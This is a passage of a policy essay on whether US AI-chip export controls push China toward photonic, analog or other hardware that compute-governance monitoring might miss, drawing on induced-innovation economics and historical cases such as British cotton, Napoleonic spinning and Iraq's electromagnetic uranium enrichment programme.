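# Do Chip Embargoes Push Rivals Toward Computing Hardware That Monitoring Cannot See?

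## Chip export controls and the monitoring of computing power

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of a good to a foreign country or allows it only under licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used such rules to keep China from obtaining the most capable artificial-intelligence chips and the machines for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, administers the rules. They are often called a "chip embargo", though they have never covered all chips and the United States has loosened them as well as tightened them.

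Some researchers want governments to steer AI partly through its hardware, by counting the same chips that export controls restrict, knowing where they are and setting rules for whoever holds a lot of them. This is called compute governance, where "compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI models, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Export controls and compute governance rest on the same facts about chips, but they may interfere with each other. If an embargo pushes China toward a different kind of computing hardware, the counting could fail in the country where the embargo's supporters most want it to work.

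### Why frontier AI takes so many chips

Frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, are neural networks, which are huge tables of numbers called weights that training gradually adjusts. Running a model mostly means multiplying these tables by lists of input numbers. Each output is a sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and each term takes one multiplication and one addition to the running total, together called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. A table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes 100 million MACs each time the model uses it, and a large model uses many such tables for each word it reads or writes.

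President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the government of training runs larger than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, sold a chip in 2023 called the H100 that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, as is usual. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 about 3,200 years, or 20,000 of them running nonstop 58 days.

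Developers have met this demand mainly by buying more chips. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010, a 350-million-fold increase in 13 years, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, a less than hundredfold increase over the same period. Companies paid for the rest because a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow together, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Serving the finished model to millions of users takes thousands more chips. Amazon's cloud business estimated that serving models made up 90% of its AI workload.

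How many MACs one chip can do per second depends first on how many transistors fit on it. Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and name it in nanometres. The number no longer gives the size of real features on the chip, but a smaller number still means denser and more efficient circuits. US rules treat nodes of roughly 16 or 14 nanometres and below as advanced.

Fast arithmetic doesn't help if data reaches the processor slowly. A large model's weights take up far more memory than the processor itself has, so it must fetch them repeatedly from outside. Manufacturers currently address this with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack memory chips and mount the stack beside the processor in the same package, where a very wide connection can deliver terabytes per second.

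Very few firms can make advanced AI chips or the machines needed to produce them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon and which only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Sastry and colleagues, writing in early 2024, put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the type of processor that most AI developers use, at over 90%. Newcomers cannot join quickly, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Even so, by 2023 Huawei was already selling phones with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip, and some analysts thought older lithography could produce high-end chips with a significant loss of efficiency.

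### The controls, 2022 to 2026

The American rules work on this supply chain at several points.

- October 2022: BIS (2022) began to require licences for exporting high-end AI chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking tools to China, and said it would refuse most applications. Its stated concerns were weapons design, military planning and surveillance.
- October 2023: BIS (2023) redrew the performance limits that define a controlled chip. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, so that buyers could not simply route chips through them.
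- December 2024: HBM came under control through BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), along with more chipmaking tools, some of them foreign products that depend on US technology.
- January 2025: BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the "AI Diffusion Rule", covered chips worldwide and the weights of some closed models; the law firm Miller & Chevalier describes three tiers of countries, running from exemption to presumed denial. A day later came a foundry rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), under which contract chipmakers must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can establish otherwise.
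- May 2025: the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. The dates come from GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of Congress.
- January 2026: for chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review of exports to China. Among the conditions are independent testing in the United States and a ceiling on shipments of half the volume that American customers receive.
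- November 2026: a new rule requires a licence for chips that the seller knows will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries. It also formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by a law firm.

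The last of these rules addressed a gap in the earlier controls, which dealt with where a chip went physically. A Chinese company could still rent time on the same chip in a Malaysian data centre. BIS (2026) described the purpose as bringing remote access into line with the restrictions on shipment. "Significant" compute means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US chip rules. A chip's TPP is 2 × its trillions of MACs per second × the bit length of the numbers. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, a small fraction of a frontier cluster.

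Policy shifted back and forth, and the retreat of 2025 was only partial. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, BIS guidance in May 2026 confirmed that shipments to Chinese-headquartered firms abroad had needed a licence all along, although the announcement about the Diffusion Rule had seemed to imply otherwise. Throughout, the controls mainly targeted conventional digital AI chips, along with the memory, tools, factories and rental arrangements around them.

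### What makes computing power governable

Sastry and colleagues give the fullest explanation of why a government would choose to govern AI through hardware, pointing to four properties of compute.

Large computing clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Sites on that scale need permits and a large power supply, and their buildings can cover several football fields, so most are easy to find on satellite images. A determined state could build underground, at extra cost. Most large data centres also hold general-purpose computers, so finding the building does not establish what runs inside it.

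Computing power is also excludable. Whoever physically holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable, and while one person is using it, another cannot. Algorithms and data are harder to restrict because anyone can easily copy them once they are published. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

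Because compute is quantifiable, an inspector can estimate what the owner of a stock of chips could build by counting the chips and multiplying by their specifications (operations per second, memory, and the speed of the links between them). Nobody can measure a research team's talent this way. The last property is the concentration of supply already described, which gives regulators only a handful of companies to deal with. Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties, and rated data, algorithms and talent high on none.

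The grades apply to one kind of hardware at one time. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the concentration of supply could change, count the incentive to decouple from the controlled supply chain among the limits of the approach, and advise governments to revisit the list of controlled technologies periodically. If a Chinese company designs a digital AI chip and a Chinese factory makes it with Chinese tools, the chip still sits in a large building that uses a lot of power, and an analyst can still estimate its operations per second. But Washington can no longer withhold it, and no American or Taiwanese company has a record of its sale. Hardware that computes in some other way could also be harder to detect if it drew much less power, or harder to measure if operations per second described its work poorly.

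### Denial and visibility

Denial means stopping a rival from getting chips, while visibility means knowing what chips it has. People often discuss both as controls, and the two share instruments, but denial relies on concentrated supply and the ability to exclude buyers, whereas visibility relies on being able to detect and quantify chips.

The October 2022 rule was almost purely a denial measure. The 2023 executive order was meant to give the government visibility. It required companies to report their biggest training runs and the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters, without denying anyone chips. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international registry of AI chips, and senators have proposed a similar measure. One bill before them in November 2026 would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips to keep them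 out of unauthorised places, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Licensing can, to some extent, both restrict access to chips and make them easier to track. To get case-by-case review for an H200-class chip, an exporter must disclose its specifications and US sales volume, submit samples for laboratory testing, and list the remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other jurisdictions. An approved sale therefore leaves a trail of documents, but a buyer who is refused still wants computing power and may look for it through undocumented channels. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented out Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting advanced chips to China. If the suspicion is right, those chips got past the controls without being tracked.

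Export controls can still be worthwhile if they make a rival's hardware harder to monitor, because a government might well accept knowing less about a rival that has much less computing power. The trade is bad only if the rival ends up with comparable capability on hardware that outsiders cannot count.

### The two questions

An embargo durably slows a rival's frontier AI if it causes a lag in capability that persists after the rival has had time to find other suppliers, build factories, and redesign its models around the hardware it can get. The lag should be measured by what the models can do, since a rival with fewer chips may use them better. It should also be compared with the lag that would have existed without the embargo. China's leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades before 2022, as BIS noted in its December 2024 rule, so some of what followed would have happened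 without any American rule.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms could use, at home or by renting. Strict enforcement, with no H200 exports, doubles the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. By 2030 the ratio is 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 if it grows fast. Under a looser policy, which lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027, then falls to 5 with slow production growth or 3 with fast growth. These scenarios project quantities of computing power, which translate only indirectly into capability. They suggest that American policy can determine much of the gap in the first year or two, and that it then depends largely on how far China adapts by making its own chips.

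A temporary lag may be enough for some purposes. Rhodium Group traces the American dispute over controls to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If that process soon gives the front-runner a decisive lead, delaying a rival during the critical months is worthwhile even if the rival could later have caught up. Anthropic and many other supporters of tight controls make roughly this argument. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, and others who expect ordinary technical progress reply that tighter rules speed up Chinese self-reliance and give up the leverage that comes from selling chips. Both effects can occur at once. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who expected tighter curbs to partly constrain access to advanced computing power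 and thought that demand for affordable AI could hasten the move to domestic chips.

The second question is what kind of hardware the rival moves to. A near substitute, such as a domestic digital AI chip, uses the same kind of technology as the embargoed chip, while a far substitute works on a different principle. Photonic processors do arithmetic with light, and analog chips use continuous quantities such as electrical currents instead of digital bits. Some researchers also want to build transistors from materials other than silicon, which would keep the arithmetic digital but could change the factories and tools needed to make the chips. Do embargoes push a rival toward such hardware, and would current rules and monitoring miss it?

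The answer is yes only if the embargo has moved money or people that would otherwise have gone elsewhere into hardware that monitoring cannot see. Chinese work on such hardware is not enough to show this, because laboratories in many countries pursue it for their own reasons. The hardware must also be good enough, and made in large enough numbers, to train or run frontier models. Otherwise, monitors have little reason to worry about it.

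## How scarcity redirects research

An embargo that makes a chip scarce changes which inventions are profitable, and so what engineers work on. Economists call this induced innovation. The idea goes back at least to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that a rise in the price of one input spurs inventions that use less of it. But a firm that runs short of a material can also abandon it and research a different one. The difference matters for monitoring because a country that gets more computing from its conventional chips still has chips that monitors can count.

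### The price effect and the market-size effect

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) sets out the standard model of how inventors respond to scarcity. Inventors can design tools for either of two inputs, and they choose the one for which a new design earns more. When one input becomes scarce, two forces pull them in opposite directions. The price effect draws them toward the scarce input, because it costs more and its users will pay more for a tool that gets extra output from each unit. But fewer units remain for the tool to work on, so inventors sell fewer tools, which is called the market-size effect.

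The balance depends on how easily users can swap one input for the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma): if the relative price of an input rises by 1%, its relative use falls by σ%. Inputs that are only useful together have a σ below 1, and inputs that can stand in for each other have a σ above 1. Acemoglu's result is then

relative reward ∝ (Z/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

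Z is the available quantity of the scarce input, and L is that of the other input. The relative reward is the profit from a new tool for Z divided by the profit from a new tool for L. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the expression omits a constant and the stock of existing tools. The exponent comes from multiplying the price effect, which varies as (Z/L)^(−1/σ), by the market effect, which varies as Z/L.

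Suppose Z falls to a quarter of its original level and L stays the same. With σ = 0.5, the price part rises 16-fold and the market part falls to a quarter, so the reward for making better use of the scarce input rises fourfold. With σ = 2, the price part doubles and the reward halves. With σ = 1, the price part rises fourfold, which offsets the smaller market part, and the reward stays the same.

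Research then reduces the reward. In the basic version of the model, inventors keep shifting until both kinds of tool are equally profitable again. With σ = 0.5, the ratio of tools for the scarce input to tools for the other input doubles, and the scarce input's relative price falls from 16 times its old level to eight times. With σ = 2, the relative price returns to its old level because inventors and users have moved to the other input.

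Both cases can apply to chips at once, since σ depends on which two inputs one compares. Let Z be advanced AI chips and L be engineers, data and electricity. No number of engineers can train a frontier model without chips, so σ is probably well below 1, and a shortage should send effort into getting more from each chip through cheaper arithmetic, less idle time and models that need fewer operations per word. Now let Z be Nvidia's chips and L be domestic digital chips that perform the same multiply-accumulates. These can replace each other fairly well, σ is probably above 1, and effort should move to tools and software for the domestic chip. (The values 0.5 and 2 are illustrations and nobody should read them as estimates for chips.)

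By this calculation, tools for photonic processors would earn far less than tools for conventional chips, even if the processors could replace those chips. Suppose photonic processors supply a thousandth as much computing power as conventional chips do. Z/L is then 1,000, and with σ = 2 and a constant of 1, a tool for conventional chips earns about 32 times as much as a tool for photonic ones. If an embargo cuts the conventional supply to a quarter, the tool for conventional chips still earns about 16 times as much. The embargo pushes research toward photonics, but the existing market still gives researchers a much stronger incentive to work on conventional chips.

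### Cotton and rare earths

The American Civil War cut off the main source of raw cotton for Britain's largest manufacturing industry. In 1860 the American South supplied 77% of British raw cotton and India 17%. After the Union navy blockaded Southern ports in 1861, output in the British mills dropped by as much as half, and India's share of cotton imports reached 74% in 1862. Indian cotton was hard to work with. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, middlemen added dirt and salt water to make it heavier, and American saw gins, which separated fibre from seed, cut its short fibres even shorter.

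Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (published in Econometrica in 2015), used this shock to study which technologies inventors worked on. He sorted British patents for preparing and spinning cotton from 1855 to 1876 into 22 categories. Three of these addressed problems particular to Indian cotton: gins, machines for opening and beating compressed cotton, and devices that removed dirt during carding. They made up 4–6% of the patents before the war, more than 15% at the wartime peak and 6% again by 1867. Compared with the other 19 categories, their patents roughly tripled. Hanlon then repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three categories, and practically none showed as large a jump.

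The new machines seem to have worked. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of their Indian cotton in 1862 and 15.5–17.9% by 1866–68, though he has to assume that the switch to Indian cotton caused the whole rise in waste at the start of the war. Indian cotton also became cheap relative to American cotton early in the war, as one would expect now that it was more plentiful, but by 1863 its relative price had recovered to the pre-war level.

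Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton and stayed relatively cheap for most of the period. But each had supplied about 3% of British imports in 1860, and inventors thought these markets too small to pursue. This market-size effect is the part of the cotton history that matters most for unconventional chips. Research went to the largest available replacement, which was processed in much the same mills.

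Rare earths, metals used in magnets, catalysts and electronics, show what happens when an input is hard to replace. China restricted exports in 2010 after a territorial dispute with Japan, and world prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level and stayed high for about five years. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) found a surge of patents outside China for using rare earths more efficiently. They estimated that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between rare earths and labour was well below 1 in many industries. Exports grew faster in industries that depended more on rare earths, by 0.35 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of exposure. In their calibrated model, the technical response offsets the losses that the restrictions would otherwise have caused abroad.

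This is good evidence that a cut-off can redirect research, but weaker evidence on the choice between saving and switching. Alfaro and colleagues count a product with no rare earths in it as an extreme case of saving them, which means the surge in patents they report includes both responses. They also infer σ from how patenting responded to prices, so the low value is not an independent check on the theory.

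### French spinning behind the blockade

In the British and rare-earth cases, manufacturers lost an input. Chip controls also remove a foreign competitor from the home market, and the closest historical match for that is French cotton spinning under Napoleon.

Britain mechanised spinning in the late eighteenth century and, until 1843, banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers. France had blueprints, industrial spies and some British mechanics, but in 1790 it had an estimated 900 spinning jennies against Britain's 18,000. In 1806 Napoleon's blockade closed the Continent to British goods, but British traders smuggled heavily through Gibraltar, Malta and Spain. Goods therefore still reached southern France by roughly the old routes, while the north went from the easiest region to supply to the hardest.

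Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, compared 88 departments, the administrative regions of the French Empire, in 1803 and 1812. She used shipping records to calculate each department's effective distance to London, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land because ships were cheaper. The average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres, and spinning grew most where the distance rose most. Across the Empire, the number of mechanical spindles grew from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of protection predicted an increase about as large as the average department's whole spinning capacity in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British competition, showed no such pattern.

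The technology that grew was the same one Britain already had. Juhász found no sign that protected departments moved to newer types of machine than the others did. Napoleon disliked depending on imported raw cotton, and in 1810 he offered a state prize of a million francs for a machine that could spin flax, a more distant substitute. But cotton was the only textile that flourished in the Empire during the wars.

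The head start lasted, with each extra spindle in 1812 leading to two or three more in 1840 and five or six in 1887, by which time the French industry had grown almost fivefold. These long-run figures are less certain than the wartime ones because the change in distance only weakly predicts 1812 spindles in the smaller sample. In the published article, Juhász (2018) also finds higher industrial output per head in the protected regions up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not afterwards.

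A country can replace a foreign good in volume and still remain well behind in efficiency for two generations. Pseudoerasmus' *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (2016), a critical essay by a pseudonymous economics blogger, points out that French protection continued for decades after the blockade. In the late 1850s French spinners still produced only about 40% as much per worker as British ones, and French yarn and cloth cost about 25% more even though French wages were more than a third lower. One can't say how much of that gap came from being denied machines and how much from having a sheltered market. In AI, a similar efficiency gap could matter more than the number of domestic chips.

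### Near substitutes before far ones

French spinners copied British machines and British mills switched to another kind of cotton. Both chose near substitutes, for fairly ordinary reasons. These can be seen in a made-up example where a government has lost its supply of foreign AI chips and can pay for any of three projects. It discounts future benefits at 10% a year, roughly as a company might.

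| Route | Cost now | Years to deliver | Chance of success | Worth if it succeeds | Expected worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that needs fewer chips | $0.3bn | 1 | 80% | $3bn | $2.2bn |
| Domestic digital chip | $2bn | 4 | 60% | $10bn | $4.1bn |
| Photonic processor | $2bn | 12 | 10% | $30bn | $1.0bn |

The last column is the chance multiplied by the worth, divided by 1.1 for each year of waiting. The photonic processor is worth three times as much as the domestic chip but returns only half its cost. Software returns by far the most, about seven dollars per dollar spent, although it solves only part of the problem. Engineers can also start on it the day after the embargo.

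The patents in Hanlon's study show the same order on a small scale. Improvements to carding machines came first, because mills could fit them to equipment they already owned. The manufacturer Dobson & Barlow took orders to alter at least 1,085 machines during the war. New gin designs often required a whole new machine and sometimes a new principle, and patents for them peaked later, in 1863–64.

Far substitutes can still be the better choice, for instance when an embargo blocks the near route. Suppose the embargo extends to chipmaking tools, and the domestic chip's chance of success drops from 60% to 10%. Its expected value falls to $0.7 billion, which makes the photonic processor the better of the two hardware projects, though no company would pay $2 billion for either. The American rules do restrict tools, so this could happen, but Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip showed that the near route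 was still at least partly open in 2023.

Patient public funding also changes the answer, because a state that discounts at 2% instead of 10% values the photonic processor at $2.4 billion, more than it costs. But that state would have funded the project before the embargo too, alongside the domestic chip. Chinese state funding for photonics can therefore be credited to an embargo only if it rises by more than it would have otherwise, or rises fastest where the controls are most restrictive.

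The third case is an old technology nearing its physical limits. If each new generation of silicon costs more and improves less, further work on silicon becomes less worthwhile for everyone, including American laboratories that face no embargo. An embargo could then at most speed up one country's search for a successor.

### Lock-in, learning and expectations

Acemoglu's formula treats σ as a fixed number, but for chips it probably rises over time. Most AI developers write their software on top of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and its large collection of code libraries. A rival chip may match Nvidia's speed on paper and still run a developer's model slowly, or not at all, until someone has rewritten those libraries. Right after a cut-off, developers can hardly swap chips, so they use the ones they have more sparingly. Once the new libraries exist, they can swap more easily, and research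 shifts toward the substitutes. Photonic and analog processors are harder to switch to, since they may also need models that tolerate their imprecision.

Alfaro and colleagues cite work on another industry where habit matters. When fuel prices rose, car makers did more research on clean engines, but their earlier specialisation still shaped what they invented.

Some of what looks like redirected research may be practice. Hanlon could not rule out that the new patents came from mechanics who got better at building machines for Indian cotton by building a lot of them. Juhász's results also fit learning by doing. *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), an American Economic Association article on her study, compares the skill of textile workers to riding a bicycle. Chip factories also get more working chips from each wafer as they process more wafers. Such learning favours whichever substitute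 goes into mass production first, which will nearly always be a near one. Lifting an embargo need not undo its effects, since the skills remain. Juhász cautions that her argument works only for countries behind the technological frontier, and that multinational companies now move technology and people around much more easily than anyone could in 1806.

The model also covers the direction of research much more fully than the amount. A shortage can raise the relative reward for research that saves chips while shrinking the profits that would have funded it. Economists who study Chinese patents and papers since the chip controls have to consider both direction and amount.

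Finally, inventors respond to the scarcity they expect. In August 1862 The Economist wrote that cotton from the American South might be scarcer and more expensive for some time, "and perhaps for ever", because the war threatened the slave system that produced it. This made a new gin look like a sound investment even to people who thought the war would soon end. Chinese chip designers have found future scarcity harder to predict, since Washington has both tightened and loosened its rules. A designer who expects Nvidia to return has less reason to spend four years on a domestic replacement, and much less reason to spend twelve on a photonic one, unless the government promises to buy it either way.

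## Embargoed states and substitutes for uranium technology, fuel and rubber

Governments that feared losing access to uranium technology, oil, nitrates or rubber have several times made that kind of promise and paid for a substitute regardless of cost. Iraq before 1991 is the most relevant case for chip controls, because gaps in the export lists helped steer it toward a technique that few people abroad were watching for. The substitutes in South Africa and Germany were mostly expensive and easy for outsiders to see.

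### Iraq's return to a 1940s technique

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share to 3–4.5% for power stations and to about 90% for weapons. Iraq bought a research reactor from France in 1976, but Israel bombed it in June 1981, just before it was to start up. Iraq then turned to enrichment. Supplier states sold equipment made specially for enrichment only under international inspection, so Iraq could not buy a plant for a secret programme.

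An Iraqi review later that year favoured electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses large magnets to sort lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way, then moved to more efficient methods and declassified much of the technology. According to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997), the review's reasons were that the method was well documented in public and that the main equipment and software were not on export control lists. The machines were also large and had no fast-moving parts, which suited inexperienced engineers. The drawbacks the review listed were a long development phase, high costs and wasteful use of uranium. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who went to Iraq after the Gulf War, adds that the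 country had plenty of cheap electricity. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who led the programme, also knew accelerators and magnets from his years in Europe.

It is hard to say how much the lists mattered. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had passed over gaseous diffusion, a standard enrichment method of the time, partly because buying the supplies would attract attention. But Iraq did work on diffusion until 1989 and failed to copy the compressors it needed, according to *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. The officials' explanation was therefore at best incomplete. Jaffar said the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the Israeli bombing. The lists probably influenced which method Iraq tried first but had little to do with its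 decision to enrich uranium.

Iraq also kept trying to get technology that the lists covered. From 1988 German experts helped it build centrifuges, for which it bought controlled materials from Western suppliers with little trouble. In all it tried at least five enrichment methods, which Albright estimates cost more than $1 billion.

The electromagnetic programme produced very little. Iraq planned two production sites, Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, each meant to yield about 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. By January 1991 the programme had made about 1,300 grams of enriched uranium, of which only about seven grams were highly enriched (above 20% uranium-235). Tarmiya's best month was November 1990, when its eight machines ran at about 5% of their design output. Iraq had planned to have its first weapon in 1991. The IAEA thought a bomb using home-produced uranium would not have been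 ready before late 1992, and Albright thought producing the uranium alone would probably have taken at least a year or two longer.

In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, the Iraqi leadership ordered a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection. Iraq had worked on substitutes for nearly a decade, but its quickest route to a bomb still depended on imported uranium.

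### Why inspectors and export lists missed it

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, the research centre where Iraq built its early separators, but under the Non-Proliferation Treaty they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Some secret work went on in buildings next to the ones they visited, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory. The agency could have called for a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and Davis and Kay found no record that any treaty member had asked for one in Iraq.

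Export lists had a similar gap, because they covered items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, while Iraq's separators needed iron, copper, vacuum pumps and power supplies that many other industries also buy. *EMIS Procurement* (2003), from the Institute for Science and International Security's Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, counts more than 5,600 tonnes of soft iron from six European companies. Iraq disguised the purpose of its orders and did the final machining itself. Iraqi officials worried that some of the copper was specialised enough to give them away, but the Finnish supplier apparently never asked about it. The supply chain had no equivalent of TSMC, whose order books would give a government most of the information it needed.

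The Tarmiya plant had a 175-megawatt substation, about seven times the power that the chips in Amazon's 20,000-H100 cluster would draw, but Iraq buried the power lines. One magnet with its coil was about 5.5 metres across and weighed over 50 tons. American analysts noticed Tarmiya during the Gulf War and thought it might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. A pilot diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the main building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. That convinced the Americans that the site was important, but they still did not know what it did.

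The explanation came from a defector and from inspectors who arrived after the war with inspection rights the IAEA had never had. On 28 June 1991 Iraqi guards refused to let a team into a military compound near Fallujah. Inspectors who had climbed a water tower inside the fence saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues drove round and photographed the separator parts on the trucks while Iraqi personnel fired shots. Iraq declared the programme in July. Even after the first finds, some specialists struggled to believe that a country had committed so much to a method they considered unpromising.

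The inspectors then overestimated what they had found. Davis and Kay wrote that Iraq had been 18–30 months from enough material for a bomb and that Tarmiya, at its design level, could have made 15–30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. Albright later concluded from Iraq's monthly progress reports that the teams had misread a performance figure. They took it for the share of time that the machines ran at full output, but it meant the share of a run spent collecting uranium, however little arrived. In 1990 the test machines at Tuwaitha had averaged about 15% of their design performance. He thought that without improvements Tarmiya might have made only a few kilograms a year. Anyone judging an unfamiliar processor by its advertised peak speed could overestimate its output in the same way.

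### How the nuclear rules caught up

The suppliers had known about the gap in their lists since the 1970s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, began in 1975 after India exploded a nuclear device made with technology from Canada and the United States. Its members discussed "grey area" goods, which had both civilian and nuclear uses, but *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) shows from British archives that they never seriously negotiated controls on them. France refused to limit sales to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities, and by 1977 the Carter administration was focusing on plutonium reprocessing instead. The group did not meet between 1978 and 1991.

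Britain learned as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be buying inverters, ordinary industrial power equipment that can also drive centrifuges. It had no working group to turn to, so it approached other manufacturing countries separately. In late 1978, British officials were still arguing over whether to license the exports.

Iraq's programme revived the group, which met in The Hague in March 1991. By April 1992 its 27 members had agreed guidelines for about 65 dual-use items (goods with both civilian and nuclear uses). They had also agreed to make significant new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons only if those states accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) called the list the most important export control initiative of recent years. Iraq was not the only cause. France had by then moved toward joining the treaty, and the chair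 of the group that drafted the list later said that the dual-use problem was not a sudden discovery. But the discovery of Iraq's programme allowed members to agree quickly on an issue that had been unresolved for more than a decade.

Inspections took longer to reform. The IAEA could take environmental samples and use satellite images under its existing agreements, but it needed new legal authority to get information about, and access to, a country's whole fuel cycle. In May 1997 its board approved a model agreement granting that authority, the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary for states. By March 2023, 141 states had one in force, according to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*.

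A dual-use list helps against methods that somebody has already thought of. The 1992 list could include what Iraq had bought because inspectors had just seen it. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors look for any undeclared nuclear activity in a state, so the protocol can work even if they have not guessed the method. Governments adapting the rules for AI hardware face a similar choice between the two approaches.

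### South Africa's uranium

South Africa developed its own method of enriching uranium, but it began before anyone had denied it much. Kelley (2020) explains in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that the country produced uranium as a by-product of gold mining and wanted to enrich it to get a higher price. The cabinet approved a pilot plant in 1969, and the next year the government announced the new process, which resembled a method under development in West Germany. The plan to use the plant for weapons dates from 1974, and the government did not tell its Atomic Energy Board to supply fuel for the country's nuclear power station until 1977.

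South Africa's enrichment process was a costly failure as a replacement for fuel bought on the world market. The commercial plant that Prime Minister Vorster announced in April 1975 was planned to begin production by 1980 and reach about 2,400 tons a year, according to a New Zealand press report, *Uranium enrichment*. Work on a smaller, "semi-commercial" plant began in 1979, and production started in 1988. *The South African nuclear fuel industry* (Auf der Heyde, 1993) found that the country's conversion, enrichment and fuel fabrication plants produced at 10 to 20 times the market price between 1988 and 1992, excluding construction costs. The enrichment plant cost 343 million rand a year to run and earned 67 million. At the peak in 1987/88, the state's atomic energy corporation received 92% of the budget of the ministry responsible for minerals and energy.

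Electricity use partly explains the cost. The process took some 10,000 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work, about 200 times as much as commercial centrifuges, which use roughly 50, calculated from a figure in World Nuclear News' *New South African enrichment process*.

South Africa's pilot plant supplied enough uranium for six completed nuclear devices, and a seventh was unfinished when the government ended the weapons programme. Foreigners knew that the country was enriching uranium, and Kelley's publisher recalls that most analysts in the 1980s assumed that a weapons programme existed. The government admitted it only in 1993, after it had dismantled the bombs. Outsiders therefore knew about the new enrichment technique and could guess its purpose, but they did not know how much uranium it had produced.

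### Coal, nitrates and rubber

Countries use fuel, fertiliser and tyres continuously and in bulk, much as AI companies use computing power, so these substitutes had to work on an industrial scale.

| Denied good | Substitute | Time from decision to output | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrates, Germany, 1914 | Ammonia made from the nitrogen in air, then turned into nitric acid | Less than a year | Same chemicals; later cheaper than mined nitrate |
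| Rubber, Germany, 1914–18 | Methyl rubber | Two years or so for a few thousand tonnes | Poor quality, high price; Germany gave it up after the war |
| Oil, Germany, 1930s and 1940s | Petrol from coal | Several years per plant, after a first large one in 1927 | Usable, at several times the price of imports |
| Rubber, Germany, 1930s and 1940s | Buna, a rubber made mainly from coal-based chemicals | Seven or eight years to reach 100,000 tonnes a year | Good for tyre treads, harder to process, expensive |
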